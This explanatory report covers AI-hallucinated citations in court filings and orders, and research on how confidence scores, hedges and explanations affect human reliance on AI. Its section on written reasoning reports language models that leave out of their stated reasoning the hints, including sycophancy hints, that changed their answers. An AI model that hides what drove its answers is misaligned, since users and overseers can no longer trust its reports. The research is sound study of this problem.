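In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief. It supplied at least six nonexistent court decisions, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and quotations from them. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers filed more text from ChatGPT, which they presented as copies of the opinions.

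In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's online database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge punished them for standing by the cases as well as for the original error.

Legal citations all follow the same format, which makes them easy for a language model to invent. The missing check was to look up each case in a legal database and read it. In several later cases, lawyers asked an AI system to do the checking instead:

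- In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist, as The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes.
- In Louisiana, a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

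Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which human review failed to catch case law invented by ChatGPT. A partner with eleven years' experience had used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief. She told the court that she knew AI could hallucinate but did not realise it could invent case law, although she had published on the dangers of unverified AI. Other partners reviewed her work, as she expected, but the lead lawyer did not think his final review included checking cases. In December 2025, the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

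Clients can suffer as well. In February 2026, the *Flycatcher* judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 towards the other side's costs. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' three briefs cited 15 cases that do not exist, according to Mondaq's *Use Of AI-hallucinated Cases Results In $100K In Penalties*. The court dismissed their claim and imposed more than $100,000 in penalties on two lawyers.

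Specialised legal software reduces the risk but does not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that research tools with built-in document search hallucinated in 17% to 33% of tests.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and the software vendor Vaquill (2026) recorded his totals on other dates:

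| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list grew much faster in 2026 than in the second half of 2025, but the pace did not increase during 2026. About two thirds of the cases are American. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict, in which 53% of 3,609 errors were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations.

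### A judge's order with invented facts

Judges and opposing lawyers can catch false citations in a brief, but this protection is weaker when the errors are in the judge's own order. In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a federal judge in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law that restricts teaching about diversity in public schools. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, reports that his order cited an appeal decision that does not exist, misidentified the parties, quoted invented legislative text, and attributed statements to fictitious people.

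A law clerk had used a generative AI tool to draft the order, and no one checked the draft against the statute and the case file before the court issued it. The district court admitted that the draft should never have gone on the record, but called the errors "clerical" and maintained that they had not affected its legal reasoning.

The appeals court disagreed. In October 2026, it overturned a preliminary injunction in the case and ordered that a different judge take over. It found that an observer might doubt the impartiality of the proceedings, and it accused the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" of manipulating the law. The invented material was therefore not the only reason the court overturned the injunction. Separately, a state judge in Oklahoma has admitted using ChatGPT for research and issuing an order that cited two nonexistent cases.

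### Who could have caught the errors?

A model failed in all four cases, but different people were in a position to notice. Google could compare each flu estimate with the CDC's figure a couple of weeks later. A nurse can't tell from one alert whether the sepsis score works, because checking it requires records of thousands of patients with known outcomes. The hospital has those records, so it and the vendor are mainly responsible for checking. A lawyer or clerk can detect an invented court case by trying to look it up.

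Better models do not remove the need for this last kind of check, and they make partial checks less effective because invented citations become rarer. A supervising lawyer who looked up ten random citations in the *Flycatcher* brief, where 14 of the 60 cases were invented, would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one invented case. The Illinois firm's lead lawyer argued that only one of the 58 cases in his brief was invented. If so, ten random checks would have had only a 17% chance of finding it.

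### What case reports leave out

Charlotin's list can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people prepare with AI. Its 2,184 bad filings would be about 2% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but about 0.02% of ten million. LawDistrict found that 60% of the American cases involved people without a lawyer, but we can't tell whether they make errors more often than lawyers do without knowing how often each group uses AI.

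It is also unclear why the list is growing. More people may be using AI, or judges may be checking citations more often. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, because better detection would also have uncovered more cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges don't normally recheck citations in closed cases, so old errors may remain unnoticed.

Counts also depend on which cases are included. Charlotin had counted 59 British cases by June 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the British barrister Lee (2026), reached 100 in October, but that total is four months more recent and includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

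Errors that someone catches in time rarely leave a public record, so case reports can't show how often checking works. The Louisiana clerk's discovery of invented quotations became known only because the lawyer later filed other invented quotations. If he had removed them all, the case would not appear in any database.

The records seldom show why a person relied on the output. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, the court ordered a lawyer to explain in detail how invented citations had entered her briefs. She described her "typical" process but never said where the citations came from, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). Lawyers who do explain themselves are usually trying to avoid a penalty, so they have a reason to plead ignorance. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents*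 (2026) notes that most of the records don't identify the language model involved.

The sepsis studies include patients with and without alerts, so they can give error rates for the score. But they don't record what doctors thought when they saw an alert, or how often doctors ignored one.

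## Do confidence scores and hedged wording help people judge when to rely on a model?

If users could see how uncertain a model was about each answer, they could check the doubtful answers and accept the rest. Most chatbots show only text, so users have to infer the model's confidence from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can do this.

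Researchers showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw, using the probabilities of the option letters or the P(True) method.

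### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers and colleagues compare two estimates of the chance that an answer is right, one from the model's internal probabilities and one from a person who has read the model's text. The calibration gap is the difference between the two estimates' expected calibration errors (ECE), and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUROCs.

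Both gaps were large when the models explained their answers in their default style. The table shows the discrimination gap.

| Model | Questions | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, so participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated the models' accuracy. Knowing the subject, or thinking they did, made little difference. With GPT-3.5, participants' ECE was about 0.29 whether or not they thought they knew the topic well.

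The choice of questions probably exaggerated how much people overrate the models. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. The same trust would have been better justified with an easier mix. The models also date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may word their answers differently.

### Longer answers and matched wording

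In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each response for 179 new participants. Each version combined low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34.

Participants' confidence rose when the wording was more confident. It also rose when explanations were longer, although the extra text did not help them judge the answers. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

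The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence p. The rule has two cut-offs, θ₁ and θ₂:

- if p ≤ θ₁, show the low-confidence version
- if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂, show the medium-confidence version
- if p > θ₂, show the high-confidence version

Both gaps narrowed for all three models, but no participant used a system that followed this rule. Steyvers and colleagues simulated it by keeping only the responses in which a participant happened to see the version the rule required. People who saw matched wording every time might learn to use it better, or they might stop noticing it.

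Matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A user who learns that the model's answer has only a 40% chance of being right is still better off following it if the best alternative is a blind guess among four options, which has a 25% chance. Knowing the uncertainty helps if the user can look the answer up, ask someone or leave the question blank, but participants in this experiment had to choose an option.

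Asking a model to hedge can also introduce new errors. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it justified the uncertainty by saying that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

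People's reactions to hedges depend heavily on the exact phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by various phrases in a simulated trivia task.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
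| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| It's most likely it's | 84% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

All the shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then come from only four judgments and could easily be due to chance. The difference between "I'm not sure" and "I'm pretty sure" is far too large to be due to chance.

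These results suggest that a hedge can work almost like a refusal. "I'm not sure" was also a common hedge in the chat models' output that Zhou and colleagues examined. If a model uses it for every answer below 60% confidence, people will ignore many answers that have an even chance of being right. Most people relied on "I would answer it's" even though it contains no claim of certainty, so a model that leaves out its hedges will still seem fairly confident. The task used prepared phrases instead of real model output, so it can't show how people react to a hedge inside a longer answer.

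*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in full answers by having 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained first-person hedges, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This is encouraging, but the benefit depends on hedges appearing mainly where the model is likely to be wrong. Researchers are still studying whether models can do this, as in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026).

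Speaker and listener may also attach different probabilities to words such as "likely". The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that people in 24 countries read such phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase reduced the mismatch. A chatbot has no published scale, so its users can't look up what probability "likely" stands for in its answers.

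Numbers only partly remove this ambiguity. People know that 75% is more than 60%, but they may disagree on whether 75% is high enough to act on. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that some studies have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium.

### High, medium and low labels

For this reason, Fregosi and colleagues used labels instead of percentages in their experiment. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles (50%), compared with about 26% for people in a pilot study.

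The researchers call a suggestion calibrated if it was right and labeled high confidence, or wrong and labeled low confidence. They call it miscalibrated if it was right but labeled low confidence, or wrong but labeled high confidence.

| | Calibrated (8 puzzles) | Miscalibrated (7 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the AI | 20 points (95% interval 18 to 23) | 2 points (0 to 4) |
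| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The two bias measures compare harmful responses with helpful ones, so a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common. Automation bias covers people who began with the right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion. Most of them kept their answer, even when the AI labeled the suggestion high confidence. Conservatism bias covers people who began with a wrong answer and then saw the right one. When the AI labeled the right answer low confidence, most of them rejected it. Low-confidence labels on right answers therefore seem to have done more harm here than high-confidence labels on wrong ones, partly because so few people started with the right answer.

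This experiment shows that people follow confidence labels, but it is weaker evidence about calibration than its terms suggest, because calibration is a property of many answers taken together. The same participants saw both kinds of suggestion from the same AI, and its high and low labels matched whether the suggestion was correct on only 8 of 15 puzzles. People who follow high labels and ignore low ones will inevitably gain on those eight and gain little or lose on the other seven. The 20 points are therefore what labels can achieve when they are always right, and no real model has labels that reliable.

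Fregosi and colleagues also had no group that saw the suggestions without labels, so the experiment can't show whether the labels helped. All participants solved the puzzles in the same order, and the calibrated and miscalibrated suggestions came with different puzzles, so puzzle difficulty may explain part of the difference.

Participants rated the AI's usefulness from 1 to 4, giving high-confidence suggestions an average of 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87. The averages for calibrated and miscalibrated suggestions were much closer, at 2.21 and 2.09. A company that judges its product by user ratings would have more reason to make it sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

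### Warning users about miscalibration

If a model's confidence is known to be too high or too low, users can be told. Li and colleagues tried this in their second photograph experiment. The table compares participants who got a warning and feedback on ten practice questions with those in the first experiment, who got neither. The AI was right 70% of the time in both experiments.

| AI's average confidence | Suggestions adopted, without → with support | Gain in accuracy (points), without → with support |
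|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% → 44.9% | 6.5 → 7.0 |
| 70% | 57.0% → 58.8% | 11.9 → 12.5 |
| 80% | 69.6% → 46.1% | 7.2 → 8.0 |

The only significant change in the table is the fall in adoption when the AI was overconfident. By the researchers' measures, over-reliance in that group fell from 41% to 32%, but under-reliance rose from 73% to 80%.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The AI in the experiment had a gap of 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points from the stated confidence of an average suggestion would have put its chance of being right at 60%. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time, so rejecting the AI's suggestions would have been reasonable.

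This can't explain the group with the underconfident AI. Their warning described an AI that reports 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time, which is a reason to follow it more. Most of them recognised that it was underconfident, yet they rated its accuracy at 4.42, compared with 4.99 in the first experiment, and adopted hardly any more of its suggestions. They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the AI was generally poor. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, whose lack of confidence may look like a lack of skill.

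### When exaggerated confidence helps

Li and colleagues found that people did best when the AI's average confidence matched its accuracy. But *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that exaggerating the AI's confidence can improve people's final decisions.

Participants answered two-option questions by placing a marker on a scale. They then saw advice marked on the same scale and could move their marker. They dated paintings, located photographs of cities, spotted sarcasm, and guessed people's income level from census data. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074, and more accurate than people alone, but participants moved their marker only about half the time.

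The researchers fitted a model of how people respond to advice, then searched for the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. They used a formula with two adjustable numbers, α and β:

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α·a + β)))

Here, a is the log-odds of the original confidence. With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence stays the same. A larger β raises the lowest confidence users can see, which is 73% at β = 1. The formula changes only the displayed confidence, so the recommended option stays the same.

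The version of the advice that worked best exaggerated the model's confidence. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) gives the example of showing 70% as 80%. In a test with 50 new participants per task, about half of whom saw the exaggerated confidence, accuracy was roughly 2% to 6% higher with it than with the original advice. In a repeat with British participants, the gain was 8.5% for paintings and 1.7% for cities.

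Suppose a person thinks a painting has a 30% chance of being Baroque and a 70% chance of being Romantic. The AI answers "Baroque", and the person moves halfway towards its stated confidence, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. If the AI gives 65% confidence, the person ends at 47.5% and still answers "Romantic". If it gives 80%, the person ends at 55% and answers "Baroque". At this weight, any stated confidence above 70% changes the person's answer.

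Whether the change is an improvement depends on how good the person's own estimate was. Suppose the AI's true confidence is 65%, the two options are equally common, and the person and the AI rely on independent evidence. We can then add the log-odds of the two estimates:

ln(0.30/0.70) + ln(0.65/0.35) = −0.85 + 0.62 = −0.23

This gives a 44% chance that the painting is Baroque, so a person whose 30% estimate was accurate should stay with "Romantic", and the exaggerated figure would mislead them. But many people are overconfident. If the paintings this person rates as 30% likely to be Baroque are in fact Baroque 45% of the time, the same calculation gives 60%, and the exaggerated figure leads them to the better answer, "Baroque".

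Exaggeration therefore helps when the advice is clearly better than the user's judgment and the user gives it too little weight. The table shows how much better the advice was in each task. The last column estimates how often the AI, rather than the user, would be right when only one of them is, assuming that their errors are independent.

| Task | Accuracy of people alone | Accuracy of the AI | AI right when only one is right |
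|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 84% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 74% |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 57% |
| Photographs (Li and colleagues) | 65.1% | 70% | 56% |

The independence assumption is doubtful, because the advice in the first four tasks came from other people, who probably found the same questions hard. But the pattern fits the results. Exaggeration helped most with paintings and cities, and the overconfident AI in Li and colleagues' experiment, which was hardly better than its users, did harm. In simulations, Vodrahalli and colleagues also found a gain of 3.1% when the advice was right 85% of the time, but only 0.7% when it was right 75% of the time.

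A developer rarely knows how a model's accuracy compares with each user's. The same chatbot may be more accurate than a user about history and less accurate about the user's job, so exaggerating its confidence would help on one question and mislead on the next. Exaggeration also raises confidence in wrong answers, which matters if the user decides how much to risk on them. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and is not yet suitable for practical use. They also assumed that people would keep responding to the figures in the same way, but users who discover the exaggeration may start to discount it.

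### Learning what a model's confidence means

People can learn to discount a model's stated confidence, at least under good conditions. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots for one second, saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim, and judged whether the claim was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful information. After each of 50 trials, participants immediately learned whether their judgment was correct, and they earned one cent if it was.

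The AI was right half the time in every group, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed. In the standard group, claims with more than 50% confidence were usually right. The threshold was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident AI. In the last group, high confidence was a sign that the AI was wrong.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
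|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did as well with a distorted AI as with the standard one, except when its confidence was reversed. In that group, 44% failed to reach 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others. People apparently find it much easier to learn that an AI is overconfident than that its confidence means the opposite of what it should.

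Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model in which people convert the AI's stated confidence c into their own estimate v of its chance of being right:

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w · ln(c/(1 − c))

The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, the person takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. On average, participants began with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, so they took a stated confidence of 60% to mean about 71%. By the end, b was about −1.9 and w about 2.8 for those with the overconfident AI, so they took the same 60% to mean about 32%.

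After each trial, b moves by a fraction of the difference between what happened (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and v. For the overconfident AI, this fraction was 0.46 after an error. Someone with the average starting values would think a claim made with 80% confidence had about an 83% chance of being right. If the claim turned out to be wrong, b would fall by 0.46 × 0.83, or 0.38, more than half of its starting value. A few confident errors are enough to change how people read the confidence figures, provided they find out about the errors.

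The experiment made learning unusually easy. Its confidence figures separated right claims from wrong ones almost perfectly, so an ideal observer could judge 97% of them correctly. Participants also had no opinion of their own to defend, because they could not tell which colour had more dots. The internal confidence of the models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had an AUROC of only 0.75 to 0.78, and users learn less from each piece of feedback with figures like these. Ten practice questions with feedback did not improve participants' decisions in the photograph experiment, but they had their own opinions and a much less informative AI.

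There seem to be no good figures on how often people get such feedback in ordinary use, but it must vary greatly with the task. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code may see an error message within seconds, while someone who asks for a historical date will usually never learn whether it was right. The lawyers who filed invented citations found out only when their opponents or the court objected. Even regular users of one chatbot may have to relearn when to rely on it after its developer replaces the model, since the new model's answers may sound confident on different questions.

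The feedback users do get is probably also a biased sample. If they mostly check answers that look doubtful, as Sah, Moore and MacCoun's results suggest, they will rarely discover the confident errors that would show a model is overconfident.

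## Do explanations and sources help people catch a model's errors?

A confidence figure can warn a user that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show where the error is, whereas an explanation might. A radiologist who could see that the pneumonia network was responding to the metal token in the corner of an X-ray would know to ignore its diagnosis. But the explanation has to accurately describe what the network responded to, and the radiologist has to look at it closely enough to notice the token.

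### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. The simplest method uses the gradient. If S is the classifier's score for a label such as pneumonia, the value for pixel i is

∂S/∂x_i

which is how fast the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. For a toy classifier with two pixels and the score 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the values are 3 and 0.5, so the map shows the first pixel as six times as important. Gradient maps of real networks tend to be noisy, and researchers have developed many variants. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. GradCAM computes the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels.

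Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the map again. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains the trained network should change in both tests.

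Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model. With two other methods, the shape of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird", so people can't judge a heat map by whether it looks right.

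*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. Researchers still use the original test, for example on a new type of image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows that a map depends on the trained network, but not that the map is correct, because usually nobody knows what the correct map would be.

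### Feature weights

For data in tables, a common method called SHAP gives each input feature a weight. It considers every subset S of the other features and measures how much the model's output changes when feature i joins them:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. Suppose a model forecasts a household's weekly electricity use from the time of year and last week's use. Its average forecast is 177 kWh. It forecasts 200 if it knows only the time of year, 170 if it knows only last week's use, and 185 if it knows both. The weight of the time of year is the average of its two effects, (200 − 177) and (185 − 170), which is +19. The weight of last week's use is the average of (170 − 177) and (185 − 200), which is −11. The average forecast and the two weights add up to 185.

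*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP to a model that forecasts energy use for a household near Paris. For one week in November 2009, the model forecast 175.4 kWh, but the household used 208.2 kWh. According to SHAP, the time of year raised the forecast by 24.0 kWh, and the use recorded one and six weeks earlier lowered it by 11.8 and 13.5 kWh. The SHAP values account for the forecast exactly, as they would if it were correct, so they don't reveal the 32.8 kWh error.

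### Written reasoning

Language models can give reasons in words, which are easier to read than weights but may leave out what changed the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions. Twelve open models answered each question without a hint and with each of six types of hint, such as one designed to exploit sycophancy. When a hint changed an answer, Young checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

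The share of such cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average for sycophancy hints was 53.9%. Young cites an earlier evaluation by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In that evaluation, reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning was not necessarily more complete.

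These percentages depend on the scoring method and the type of hint. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on some hints their agreement was hardly better than chance. Young also cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. Another possible reason is that the final answers are shorter and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not find out about the hint.

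An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a chatbot's supporting details are reasons why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. The computer-checked proofs that ChatGPT produced for open conjectures are good evidence regardless of how the model found them. But most explanations aren't checked by computer, so users have to evaluate them.

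### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% accuracy with AI advice and explanations, but they would have reached 87.0% by copying the AI.

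Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 people they recruited either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who received AI advice saw a confidence figure with it. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the suggested answer.

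On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice with a confidence figure were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, not a significant difference. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

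One exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after every review whether they had been right. They may have realised that the AI was making obvious mistakes and started to ignore it.

The researchers also tested an interface that highlighted words supporting both the AI's label and the opposite one when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. This made participants less likely to agree with low-confidence advice, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so a participant who became equally sceptical of all this advice would have rejected more good advice than bad.

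### The cost of checking

People may accept wrong advice because checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and this path crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

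The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares, presumably because following a line is much easier than solving a maze of that size. When participants received the path as written directions instead ("left, up, right"), they over-relied on the AI about as much as people who saw no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

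The earlier example of a two-minute check assumed that it always catches the error, but real checks can miss errors. If p is the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss that this prevents and c the cost of the check, checking pays on average when

p · d · L > c

Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error would waste an hour. The figures in the table are invented.

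| What the user receives | Time to check | Chance of catching an error | Average time saved | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 8 minutes | 90% | 5.4 minutes | No |
| Answer with a fluent argument | 1 minute | 10% | 0.6 minutes | No |
| Answer with a link to the relevant passage | 2 minutes | 80% | 4.8 minutes | Yes |

An explanation can also change the user's estimate of p. If the link itself makes the user think that the chance of an error is only 3%, the check seems to save 1.4 minutes and no longer looks worthwhile, although it would still save 4.8 minutes on average. Explanations can therefore make checking cheaper and still lead people to do less of it. (The inequality ignores another cost, which is that a check may lead the user to reject a right answer.)

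Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward. Participants over-relied on the AI less when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned 1 cent. Since the AI was wrong about one time in five, a check that always led to the right exit would be worth about 10 cents at the higher reward and 0.2 cents at the lower one. In most of the other studies, participants earned $4 for 20 minutes. At that rate, 10 cents pays for 30 seconds of checking and 0.2 cents for about half a second.

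This may also be why explanations didn't help with beer reviews. Participants took about 17 seconds to judge each review, so highlighted words could save them little time. Mazes suit explanations unusually well, because the path contains everything needed to check the answer, and every wrong answer in the experiment had a visible flaw.

### Narratives about predictions

Researchers have started using language models to turn feature weights into prose for people without statistical training. Lukassen and colleagues found that these narratives score highly for plausibility and coherence. Their later paper, *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether the narratives improve decisions about the electricity forecasts.

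The judges in these tests were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same two models that wrote the narratives. The prompts described them as having a limited background in statistics, but no people took part. The results are therefore evidence about how two language models respond to explanations, and can only suggest what to look for in people.

In the first experiment, the judges estimated whether a forecast's error was small, medium, large or very large, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the forecast and the input data.

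| Additional information | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| SHAP weights | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| Error statistics for the forecasting model | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| Weights and statistics | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| Weights, statistics and narrative | 39.2% | 3.92 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. But when the judges were wrong, their average confidence rose from 3.46 with no additional information to 3.90 with all of it. Adding the narrative to the weights and statistics didn't raise confidence significantly, so the narrative was not the main cause. The judges were also bad at the task. The error was medium in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always answered "medium" would have been right 48% of the time.

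A second experiment gave the judges either the correct narrative or one about a different week. Their average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raised confidence regardless of its content. That is plausible, but the effect of the wrong narrative fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

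The strongest result came from forecasts based on corrupted data. The researchers replaced the household's past consumption with implausible values, such as very low use in winter, and asked the judges whether the resulting forecasts were reliable. The judges identified 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no narrative and 15% when they saw one. The narratives described the implausible values as if they made sense.

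Even with correct data, a narrative could be falsely reassuring. GPT-4o wrote that the reader could reasonably trust the forecast for the November week within a margin of 25 kWh, but the error was 33 kWh.

### Sources

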